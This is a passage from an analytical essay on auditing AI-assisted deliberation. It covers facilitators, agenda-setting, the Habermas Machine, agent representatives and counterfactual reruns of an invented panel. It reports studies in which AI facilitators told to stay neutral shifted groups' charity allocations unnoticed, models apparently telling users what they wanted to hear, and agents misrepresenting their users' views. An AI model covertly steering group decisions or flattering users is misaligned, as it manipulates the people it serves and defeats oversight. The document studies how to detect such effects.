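Neither style raised agreement significantly more than having no facilitator. Scores had little room to rise, since at least half of the unfacilitated groups ended with the maximum. But the facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points under one style and 3.8 under the other (p < 0.001 for both, Welch's t-test).

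Parisi and colleagues designed the study to test agreement, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two styles make 18 comparisons. If facilitators had no effect, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a value below 0.001 would be unlikely. The test would also exaggerate the evidence if it counted group members separately, because three people who have just agreed on a split are closer to one observation than to three.

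By a rough calculation that gives every group equal weight, the two facilitators reduced the Global Fund for Women's share by only about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study distributed. In the first study, the Gemini facilitator seemed to raise the share of the IFAW, an animal welfare charity, but this evidence is weaker because that study had no unfacilitated groups of its own for comparison.

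Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The message counts do not support the claim about inclusiveness, since people wrote slightly less with a facilitator present and quieter members did not catch up with talkative ones. Parisi and colleagues also report greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the shares moved. This claim has less support than the others, because their questionnaire has no item on trust, and average ratings for satisfaction, feeling heard and working well together were either the same or 0.1 points lower with a facilitator. Nobody in the study could have objected to the shift, because each group discussed each charity only once and never saw what other groups decided.

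### What one group's transcript could show

In one discussion from the first study, a group had to choose between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested 40 per cent for each animal charity and 20 for the orphans. Another had given everything to the animals but offered to change. The Gemini facilitator restated both positions as percentages and noted that the second would leave the orphans with nothing. The first member said that 50 per cent for each animal charity would be fine too. The facilitator proposed that split and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. Three members agreed to the split.

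A reader of this transcript would see a polite chair giving the losing charity a last chance. Parisi and colleagues suspect that this is how facilitators steer, because restating an extreme proposal in exact figures makes it a reference point for everyone else. The transcript fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that three people who preferred animals would have reached the same split on their own.

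A group's final figures would not reveal the facilitator's influence either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfacilitated groups give a charity 37 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a facilitator lowers the average by 5.5 points. A group that gives 30 per cent would look unremarkable, since about one unfacilitated group in four would give that little or less. The facilitators' instructions would not arouse suspicion. In the second study, they required the model to be neutral and to introduce no ideas of its own, and they did not favour any charity. Parisi and colleagues could measure the shift because they had randomly assigned some groups to have no facilitator.

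An attentive reader could catch other faults. In another discussion, the GPT-5 mini facilitator opened with three ready-made splits, one labelled "urgent need", and a participant simply picked that one. Later it misread another participant's figures, giving the rainforest charity 40 per cent when that person had asked for 20.

The unfacilitated result is a point of comparison, not necessarily the right answer. Strangers chatting for five minutes may choose badly, and a facilitator's questions may improve their choice. But nobody had decided that the Global Fund for Women should get less, and the organisers would have missed the difference if they had looked only at agreement and satisfaction.

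### More facts, the same decisions

Everyone in the charity study had the same information. Alsobay and colleagues instead tested facilitation on a hidden profile like the one Stasser and Titus used. Their 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Together, the 30 facts about the cities favoured one, but each member's own sheet favoured another. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, and some had an extra participant as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds and had no information about the cities.

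Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than unfacilitated groups. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unfacilitated groups. This is probably partly because GPT-4o singled out quiet members more readily than the human facilitators did. It addressed an individual in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. However, only 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the unfacilitated groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

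Alsobay and colleagues then scored the cities using only the facts each group had mentioned, and the best city scored highest in 63 per cent of the GPT-4o groups and 60 per cent of the unfacilitated ones. Most groups had discussed enough facts to get the answer right, but many still chose the city they had favoured at the start. An inspector could detect this by adding up the facts in the transcript. An inspector who instead judged the discussions by how many facts came up and how many people spoke would rate the AI-facilitated groups higher, although their decisions were no better.

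### Which questions reach the experts

Participants in a deliberative poll propose questions for the experts, but the experts have time to answer only a few. Whoever picks the final list controls part of the agenda. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a list leaves out a sizeable group of participants.

The standard is justified representation, an idea from the theory of elections. If 60 people can ask six questions, ten people's fair share is one question. A slate of questions fails if at least ten people all prefer a participant's question that was left off, and the one who likes that question least still likes it more than any of them likes any question on the slate.

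The test needs to know how much each person would like each question, which nobody has asked them. De and colleagues estimate this with software that converts each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then run the test in four steps:

1. Score each question by how similar it is to the one each participant proposed.
2. Find each participant's best score among the questions on the slate.
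3. For every proposed question, find the largest group whose members all score it above some level and score everything on the slate at or below that level.
4. Divide the size of the largest such group by the number of people who deserve one question.

In the first panel examined, participants proposed 57 questions and the moderator chose eight. The test counts each proposed question as one person, so a group of about seven people deserved a question. The largest overlooked group had six members, which gives a score of 0.84. A score below 1 passes.

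De and colleagues applied the test to 12 panels from polls on American political reform and on AI, and the moderators' slates failed in six. In the worst case, the moderator chose 11 questions out of 293, and about 60 people preferred the same omitted question, though a group of 27 would have been large enough to deserve one. Slates drawn at random did worse on average than the moderators', with a mean score above 1 in every panel. A program that searched the participants' questions for the most representative slate always passed, which was guaranteed because it minimised the same score. GPT-4o wrote new questions summarising the proposals. Its slates had a mean score above 1 in three panels, but the best of its 100 attempts passed in all 12.

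The estimates of what people want are rough, because someone who asks about the cost of ranked-choice voting may care even more about whether it is fair, and De and colleagues could not ask the original participants. The results held up when they repeated the scoring with two other language models. Moderators may also have had good reasons to pass over a popular question, such as a briefing paper that had already answered it.

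The audit checks an outside list against the record, as auditors do to find missing debts. The list here is the set of questions participants proposed, so the audit cannot detect a question that nobody proposed. It also protects groups only in proportion to their size. If five of the 57 people had asked who has the right to change the voting system, a slate that ignored them could still pass the audit. De and colleagues have added the audit to an online platform that organisers in more than 50 countries have used, so moderators can run it before the experts start speaking.

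### Which issues a conversation brings up

People also talk to chatbots about politics without a group or moderator. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effect of these conversations with that of deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans gave their views before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The conversations covered 65 policy proposals that participants in four earlier polls had debated. A control group chatted about travel.

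Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political and the AI questions, and the control group showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, did not shrink after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

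They regard the match as initial evidence that the models' influence is benign, because people with different politics can accept a deliberative poll as fair. They acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing papers. If the briefing writers and the models drew on the same published arguments, both would omit the same things and still agree with each other. The six models also had very similar effects, so an organiser who replaced one with another to check for bias would learn little.

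The researchers chose the topics of those conversations, but voters who ask a chatbot about an election often let it choose the issues. Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the issues, candidates and parties that chatbots emphasised during Norway's 2025 election campaign with those in search results and on news sites. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots stressed much the same issues and candidates as the news did. They differed mainly in giving all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the large ones.

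When the question included personal details such as the user's job or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties, and which ones depended on the question. In a small survey of voters, Geiß found little effect so far, because few people used chatbots for this purpose and most of those who did asked ordinary questions. He sees a risk that users and chatbots could together start a spiral in which people hear more and more about their own side.

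The same thing could happen before a citizens' panel meets. If members prepare by asking a chatbot and mention their jobs, each may arrive with a different idea of what the main issues are. This might widen the discussion, but a farmer might also never hear of an issue the chatbot mentioned to nurses. The panel's transcript would begin after these conversations.

### The Habermas Machine and its successors

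The best-known system for AI-assisted deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

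In experiments in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine also gave minority views extra weight after the round of criticism, so it did not simply repeat the majority's opinion.

The organisers still choose the question, and a position can win only if the drafting model includes it in a draft. The original system excluded exact duplicates but did not ensure that the drafts covered a range of views. If the invented council put its question about space resources through such a system, every draft might propose a percentage to reserve. The criticism round would help only if a member thought to object that the council had no right to reserve anything.

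A later system lets participants' agents fill such gaps. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then deliberates on the user's behalf. An agent that finds an important position missing can add a statement, and all the agents rank the statements. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. It ranked as the most representative, but its statements were vague. A single model told to be specific wrote statements that officials could act on more easily, but the agents were less likely to accept them as their own.

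The agents' opinions were also probably more alike than their users' opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, although there were only 33 of these. A weekly email invites users to correct what their agents write, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. A log of this kind may seem to contain 54 points of view when it contains far fewer, and the users' silence is weak evidence that they agree.

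In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied which agents have the most influence on a deliberation's outcome. They first ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. All of these ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers therefore ran almost 6,000 more deliberations in which agents divided a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Agents moved the result closer to their person's wishes when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated exact figures or spoke later. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

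An inspector could see from the log who spoke last and which model each agent used, but would need many deliberations with these features varied at random to learn that they affected the outcome. The researchers also fixed the four priorities in advance, so no agent could win money for a fifth.

Anthis and colleagues then had 746 people try three processes: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, with ratings 68 per cent of the way from the worst option to the best for satisfaction and 82 per cent for fairness. These ratings cannot show whether the process steered the participants.

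### Do AI summaries weaken democracy?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions, although they think models could help people find information and hold leaders to account. They base part of their argument on evidence that models capture common but uninformative points well and miss rare, important ones. A summary of a public consultation might therefore omit a single brilliant proposal, or the few people who say that a policy would seriously harm them. When researchers used models to summarise comments to an American government agency, the summaries often changed the comments' meaning in subtle but significant ways.

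Lazar and Manuali grant that civil servants who summarise consultations are biased too. They set a higher standard for machines because many people's biases may partly cancel out, while one model used everywhere repeats the same bias, and because nobody can hold a model accountable. They also accept that good summaries would help democracy, since officials could take in far more of what the public tells them.

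Their evidence about accuracy dates from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since, so invented or distorted comments are probably a smaller problem now. Omission is harder to fix by improving the model, because any summary of 10,000 comments has to leave most of them out, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

A second objection is that when a model writes the group's conclusion, the people who lose cannot check how it got from their opinions to that text. After a majority vote, the losers can see how the count produced the result, which gives them a reason to accept it. Defenders of the Habermas Machine can reply that its voting rule is explicit and anyone can recompute the winner from the rankings. But a model predicts those rankings and drafts the options. Organisers could deal with part of this by asking members to rank the drafts themselves, though members would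 still be choosing from a list that a model wrote.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies need AI to suggest new options, because an open debate will usually produce a wide enough range of proposals. The history of air pollution in Gary counts against this, since for years hardly anyone there pushed for a remedy that a neighbouring town had already adopted. They argue more convincingly that people who send an agent to deliberate do not meet their opponents and so have less chance to change their minds. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether users change their views when their agents deliberate for them.

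Organisers who keep the original comments can check a summary for omissions. An inspector would draw comments at random and look for the main point of each in the summary. This should reveal whether the summary leaves out a common complaint, but a random sample will usually miss a rare one. A second model could search all the comments for points missing from the summary, and it would be a better check if it did not share the tendency of the model that wrote the summary to miss unusual points.

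## Rerunning a deliberation with changed questions

Researchers could measure how AI facilitators moved money between charities only because some groups had no facilitator. The organisers of an AI panel can create a similar comparison afterwards by keeping the agents and rules the same, changing something the council chose beforehand, and letting fresh copies of the agents deliberate again.

A counterfactual prompt is a rerun of the same deliberation with one input changed, to see whether the conclusion changes. This works better with AI agents than with people, who remember the first meeting. The procedure has five steps:

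1. List the choices that somebody made before the first entry, covering the question, options, premises, wording and evidence.
2. Write at least one serious alternative to each.
3. Rerun the deliberation with one choice changed, then with several changed together.
4. Compare the conclusions on a measure chosen in advance.
5. Where they differ, restore the original inputs one at a time to find which made the difference.

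Repeating a deliberation with identical inputs tests only for chance variation. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, eliminated chance variation from a committee of five AI agents, so every exact rerun produced the same transcript. Matching reruns therefore couldn't show whether the decision was robust. When the researchers reworded the task without changing its meaning, the committee often decided differently.

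### The space panel in 72 runs

Suppose auditors rerun the invented panel on space resources. Each run opens with one question for discussion and ends with a vote on a list of policies, and the auditors record whether the panel recommends reserving 30 per cent. They write four opening questions, three lists of policies, three premises about who counts, and two wordings of the 30 per cent policy. Testing every combination takes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 runs. The results below are invented.

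| Input | Version | Runs | Runs recommending 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | How much should we reserve? | 18 | 6 |
| | Who is entitled to decide? | 18 | 0 |
| | Should anyone use these resources on a large scale yet? | 18 | 6 |
| | What do people now alive owe to later generations? | 18 | 6 |
| Options | 10, 30 or 50 per cent | 24 | 6 |
| | Every tenth per cent from 0 to 100 | 24 | 6 |
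| | 10, 30 or 50 per cent, a delay, or rules that lapse after 20 years | 24 | 6 |
| Who counts | Humans | 24 | 18 |
| | Humans and animals | 24 | 0 |
| | Humans, animals and digital minds | 24 | 0 |
| Wording | "Reserve for later generations" | 36 | 9 |
| | "Withhold from everyone now alive" | 36 | 9 |

The panel recommends 30 per cent in 18 runs. All 18 assume that only humans count, and none opens by asking who is entitled to decide. Changing the list of options or the wording does not change the recommendation. An inspector with only the original log could not have known which of the council's choices affected the recommendation. After the reruns, the inspector can ask about two of them, the assumption that only humans count and the choice of opening question.

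Changing one input at a time would have identified the same two choices in nine runs, the original and eight variants. This method can fail when inputs interact. For example, the word "withhold" might incline the agents towards rules that lapse after 20 years. If the council's list doesn't include such rules, the agents may still vote for 30 per cent as the best option available. They may also stay with 30 per cent if the auditors add the rules but keep the word "reserve". In that case, the result changes only when the auditors change both inputs.

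Running every combination soon requires a lot of computation. Five alternative sets of evidence would raise the number of runs from 72 to 360, and each run might occupy thousands of agents for months. Auditors could run a random sample of the combinations, or shorten the debates at the risk of testing a different process.

### Precedents in surveys and statistics

Pollsters have long tested wording with a split ballot, dividing a sample at random and asking each half a different version of a question. Because the division is random, the halves differ only by chance and by the wording. In the 1941 survey on speeches against democracy, the gap between "not allow" and "forbid" was 16 points. If each half had 500 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points.

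Statisticians later applied the idea to choices that researchers make after collecting their data. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed two published studies on whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported opposite effects in single women and women in relationships. To analyze their data, they had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude.

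Steegen and colleagues listed reasonable alternatives for each choice, taking many from the original team's other papers. The five choices in the first study had 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 alternatives, which makes 180 combinations. Sixty of these were inconsistent, leaving 120 analyses of the same 275 women. The second study, of 502 women, gave 210 analyses.

In the first study, the published effect on religiosity was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. That is about 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance if there were no effect. In the second study, 88 of the 210 analyses gave a significant result.

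The researchers also traced some of the variation to its source. For social attitudes in the second study, the result depended heavily on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". It was usually significant if they counted these women as single but not if they counted them as in a relationship. For voting preferences, they found no consistent pattern.

Steegen and colleagues point out that researchers who commit to one analysis before seeing the data cannot choose one to suit the results, but readers still see only one set of choices. Similarly, a council that publishes its question before the panel meets cannot adjust it to suit the answer, but nobody learns how the panel would have answered a different question.

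The list of alternatives can also come from many people making their own choices. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 footballers and the referees they had met, and asked whether dark-skinned players were more likely than light-skinned ones to receive red cards. The 61 analysts used 21 combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Their estimates of the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players and nine did not.

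The teams' prior beliefs, their expertise and their peers' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences. Part of the spread probably came from how teams read the question. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, or whether they get more for the same conduct, and only the second requires allowing for how and where they play. A reader with only one team's report would have seen competent work and one estimate, with no sign that other teams had read the question differently.

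### AI analysts with different instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this exercise with AI agents. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data, using four models and five sets of instructions. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the agent to hunt for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 percentage points in one dataset and 66 in another.

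An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of the runs. It rejected 57 per cent of those with the most biased instructions and 23 per cent of those with neutral instructions, so inspection caught some of the bias. But the instructions also shifted the results among the runs that passed. Each of those analyses was defensible on its own, and the researchers could see the bias only by comparing groups of runs.

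Milder instructions had less effect in that study, where calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The personas that organisers assign to a panel's agents are therefore also worth varying in a rerun.

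### Separating an effect from noise

One run per version is not enough if runs vary by chance. Suppose the panel chooses 30 per cent in 9 of 10 runs with the council's wording and in 8 of 10 runs with another wording. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance half the time. If the panel instead chose 30 per cent in only 3 of 10 runs with the second wording, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about once in 100 times.

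Repeated runs show how much the panel varies when nothing changes, but not how much it reacts to an edit of any kind. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of 919 medical exam questions when the patient's gender was changed, and to 14.1 per cent when a sentence was only paraphrased. Changing the gender also means changing some words, so the first figure combines the effect of gender with the effect of editing and doesn't measure gender bias alone.

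They recommend comparing each meaningful change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. Matching the size matters because, on one question about medical care, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 per cent as paraphrases altered more of the text. They used this baseline to repeat an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for exclamations and other colourful language in the smaller model.

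Comparing an edit's effect with the effect of paraphrasing is a stricter test than comparing it with the variation between repeated runs. In the same medical study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the model's ordinary variation, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. The stricter test can miss real effects, because a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline, and because the medical study used only 100 cases. To check that their method could detect a large effect, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The models changed their answers 87 and 96 per cent of the time.

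Auditors of the space panel could use the same method to test whether counting animals matters, comparing that change with several edits of similar length that leave the premise alone. They should also compare the votes, because a premise could cut support for the 30 per cent option from 95 to 85 per cent without changing the winner. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a model had to classify a biography as a professor's or a nurse's. Making the person female consistently lowered the probability the model gave to "professor", but changed its final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

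Deliberation can amplify the effect of small changes in wording or formatting. Shimao and colleagues gave their committee 12 policy scenarios, each in 20 versions: the original, ten AI rephrasings and nine formatting changes. People checked that every version kept the same facts and options. Over 20 rounds of discussion, committees given different versions of the same scenario diverged, and in many scenarios they reached different decisions. When the agents judged independently, their decisions often varied less. Agents respond to each other's arguments, so a small difference in the first round can grow.

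Committee design affects how quickly committees drift apart. When the researchers cut the number of earlier arguments that agents could draw on from 15 to 3, the drift was slower in all four scenarios they tested. Some models are also less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *EconEvals* (2025) reports that changing the person's name across 36 versions of a prompt had a relatively small effect on six models' scores in a test of economic patience.

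When a conclusion does change, auditors can check why more reliably by testing explanations than by reading the two logs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns each explanation into a claim that a particular edit will change how often the behaviour occurs, and then tests it. In one case, how often a model misstated a function's range depended on whether the inputs were named "max" and "min" or "a" and "b". Other explanations had seemed promising enough to test, but the edits they suggested changed the rate by 15 percentage points or less. The paper warns that explanations of a model's behaviour are often compelling and partly wrong.

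*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) studies a five-agent committee whose deliberations can be replayed exactly, so researchers can change one token (a word or part of one) and trace the effects through 20 rounds. The paper does not claim that every such change alters the final decision.

### How much reassurance an unchanged answer gives

Suppose the auditors try 60 variants and the conclusion never changes. The formula for sampling a log for faulty entries applies here too. If a share r of all such variants would change the conclusion, n randomly chosen ones all leave it alone with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest r compatible with seeing no change makes this probability 5 per cent:

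(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r ≈ 3/n

If none of 60 variants changes the conclusion, the upper limit on r is about 5 per cent. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and said it works for more than 30 cases. If one of the 60 variants changes the conclusion, the upper limit rises to just under 8 per cent.

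The limit applies only to the kind of variant the auditors sampled. If all 60 are paraphrases of the council's question, the result means few such paraphrases would change the answer. It doesn't show what would happen if the panel counted animals, just as the 36 names in *EconEvals* were not a test of other changes to the prompt. The 72 runs of the space panel are not a random sample either, because the auditors wrote the versions by hand and combined them.

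A random sample will usually miss a rare but decisive case, as it would in a log, and that case might be the question the council least wants the panel to discuss.

### Who writes the variants

Whoever writes the alternatives sets an agenda for the test. A council that wanted to protect its 30 per cent figure could vary the premise by replacing "human beings" with "people" or "members of our species", and write four opening questions that all ask how much to reserve. The panel might then recommend 30 per cent in all 72 runs, and the council could announce, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 4 per cent of variants would change the conclusion.

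Critics can also manipulate the share of runs that support a conclusion by adding premises. In the invented results, the panel recommended 30 per cent in a quarter of the runs. If a critic added three more premises that give animals a claim, and none of the new runs recommended 30 per cent, the share would drop to 18 of 144, or one-eighth, although nobody had learned anything about the original choices. The share is therefore not the probability that the conclusion is right.

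*Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), distinguishes defensible alternatives from equivalent ones. An alternative is defensible if a researcher could justify it on its own. Two alternatives are equivalent if they can reasonably stand in for each other, for example because they measure the same thing. A psychologist might score a test by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both methods are standard, but they measure different things, so an average of their results would be hard to interpret.

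"Reserve for later generations" and "withhold from everyone now alive" are meant to describe the same policy, so a panel that answers them differently needs to explain the inconsistency, unless the two phrases point it to different reasons. The premises about who counts, by contrast, are rival moral positions, so the panel should probably answer differently under each. The auditors should report each answer beside its premise instead of averaging them, as in "30 per cent if only humans count, more if animals do".

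Short and colleagues suggest finding alternatives through a systematic literature review, a panel of experts, or independent teams who each propose the method they prefer. They advise researchers to record the combinations they reject, with reasons, and to register the list before running anything. Steegen and colleagues accept that any such list is subjective, but think reporting a single combination is much more misleading.

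Registration keeps a council from secretly dropping inconvenient runs, but the council can still register a biased list of question variants. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) notes that researchers can still selectively add or omit alternatives, and proposes collecting them from a wider group. For a contested moral question, the council's opponents are likely to be the most useful contributors, because they have a reason to propose the variants it would leave out.

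Rerunning a deliberation can test only the questions that someone has thought of. The 72 runs included "Who is entitled to decide?" because an auditor had noticed that the council never asked it. If the auditors had shared the council's assumption, the table would have had only three opening questions, each with six runs recommending 30 per cent, and the auditors would have reported that the choice of question made no difference.

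### Blind spots that all the runs share

Auditors could ask the agents to propose missing questions, but copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Running the model more often helps only with issues it sometimes raises.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models analysing the same data with the same settings can reach different results. It advises researchers to run a task many times and use models from at least two providers, though its evidence comes from one task and one dataset. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, different models with the same instructions often disagreed about two of the three datasets but agreed much more closely about the third. Rerunning a deliberation with a different model is therefore useful, but models may agree only because they learned from the same texts.

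Reruns may also not be independent of the first result. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some AI analysts recalled the published findings about red cards from their training instead of analysing the data they were given. If the council publishes the panel's 30 per cent and a later model trains on the news reports, a rerun with that model could repeat the answer from memory. Auditors would do better to keep the original model, its settings and every file the agents read, though an exact rerun would be impossible if the developer withdrew the model.

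### Sensitivity without steering

If a conclusion changes when an input does, whoever controlled that input could have used it to steer the panel, but the change does not show that anyone did. Shimao and colleagues' committees changed their decisions when researchers with no preferred outcome made harmless changes to the wording. Every agenda also favours some options, so even a council acting in good faith will have made choices that affected the result.

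A changed conclusion should add only a little to an inspector's suspicion of steering, as invented figures can illustrate. Suppose 90 per cent of steered deliberations change their conclusion under at least one of the auditors' variants, and 60 per cent of unsteered ones do too. An inspector who initially put the chance of steering at 20 per cent should raise it to about 27 per cent after seeing a change. If no variant changes the conclusion, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent, a much larger shift. But these figures assume that the variants include the inputs a dishonest council would have used. If the council wrote the variants itself, steered and unsteered deliberations might keep their conclusions equally often, and an unchanged conclusion would then be no evidence against steering.

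Auditors learn more from this test about the conclusion than about the council. If they restore the question "Who is entitled to decide?" and the panel no longer recommends a reserve, the omission affected the recommendation, whatever the council's motive.

A panel that never changes its answer may also be flawed, because some inputs should matter. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures how sensitive a model is, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Tennant and colleagues found too little sensitivity in Claude Opus 4.6. When they took dilemmas that an AI agent might face and added a relevant new reason to act, the model's advice moved by only 0.15 points on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, although it did respond to new reasons against acting. If the space panel recommended 30 per cent both with and without the premise that animals count, the auditors should check whether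 the agents had used the premise.

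## Rival agendas

The auditors who reran the space panel could test only the questions they had thought of. Another remedy is a rival agenda, a separate list of questions, options and premises that an independent or opposed party draws up.

Suppose the council still asks how much of space to reserve and offers 10, 30 or 50 per cent. An animal welfare group and a coalition of small states may each instruct their own panel, with the same number of agents and computing time as the council's. The welfare group asks which beings have a claim on the resources. The small states ask who is entitled to decide, and one of their options is a treaty that every country would have to ratify. All three parties submit their questions and options before seeing the others'. A fresh copy of the panel deliberates on each set, and the organisers publish the three logs together. If the council's panel chooses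 30 per cent and the small states' panel concludes that nobody may reserve anything without a treaty, readers learn that the council's result depends on a point missing from its own log.

### Proposals, minority reports and a citizens' council

Rivals can also add to someone else's agenda without running their own deliberation. An open right of proposal lets anyone with enough support put an item on the list. Levine and Plott's laboratory group defeated a planned agenda after a straw vote, but its members could still choose only among the experimenters' five options and would have needed a right of proposal to add a sixth.

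At the end of the process, members who reject the group's conclusion can write a minority report and use it to dispute the question as well as the answer. In 1909 a British royal commission on the Poor Laws, which governed relief for the destitute, produced such a report. The majority wanted to reform the relief system, while Beatrice Webb and three other commissioners wanted to abolish it and asked how the state could prevent destitution in the first place. But only commissioners could sign a minority report, and the government had chosen the commissioners.

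The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of fewer than 80,000 people with its own parliament, gives the choice of topics to a separate body. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*, a permanent Citizens' Council picks the topics, temporary citizens' assemblies discuss them and write recommendations, and the Council then follows up the recommendations with parliament. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that the permanent secretary, an employee of the parliament, selects the Council's 24 members at random from people who have served in an assembly.

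Residents can propose a topic if they collect 100 signatures, or roughly one resident in 800. Party groups in parliament and any two members of the Council can also propose topics. The public submitted 23 topics in 2019, on subjects including the cost of living, education, the environment and the German language. Because the proposals come from outside, an inspector can list the ones the Council passed over, which nobody could do for the space panel.

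The 2019 law that set up the scheme gives it a great deal of independence in choosing topics, according to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. Some of that independence may be weakening. The second account titled *The Ostbelgien Model*, which looks back over five years, explains that parliament can now ask the citizens for advice on topics it expects to be political priorities. This could give citizens a say before politicians settle a policy, but it also lets politicians fill places on the agenda. The number of places has also shrunk. The original plan was for one to three assemblies a year, but staff and Council members could not keep up with the recommendations, and the law now provides for five in each term of parliament.

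In most citizens' assemblies, the commissioning public body has more control over the agenda, and Pfeffer, in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, writes that whoever sets the agenda has substantial power. Involve's *Myth*, a reply to the charge that those in power rig assemblies, points to the advisory groups that design the briefing and to the evidence that organisers put online. These safeguards do less to protect the choice of question, because the commissioning body has usually made it before the advisory group meets. *Gatekeepers or Guardians*, which draws on research into the Irish assemblies, argues that anyone assessing an assembly's integrity should also examine what happened before its members first met and after they went home.

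Citizens who want full control of the agenda can organise an assembly themselves, but they may be ignored. Bussu and Fleuß find in *Citizens’ assemblies* that assemblies led by civil society leave room for citizens to set the agenda but struggle to have a tangible impact, because they have weak or no links to decision-making institutions. The small states' panel could keep an excellent log, and the council might never read it. East Belgium's arrangement is unusual because citizens can choose a topic and parliament must respond.

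### When competing parties reveal the facts

Courts and parliaments rely on the idea that opponents will expose whatever the other side hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this idea in a model where parties can withhold facts but can prove whatever they disclose. They found that competition between the parties is not generally enough to make up for a decision-maker's naivety or lack of information, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' own interests. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing parties and well-developed scepticism.

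Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the main condition in *Competition in Persuasion*. All the facts come out if, whatever they are, at least one party wants them known. A party who would gain from correcting a mistaken view will produce the proof, so no mistaken view can last.

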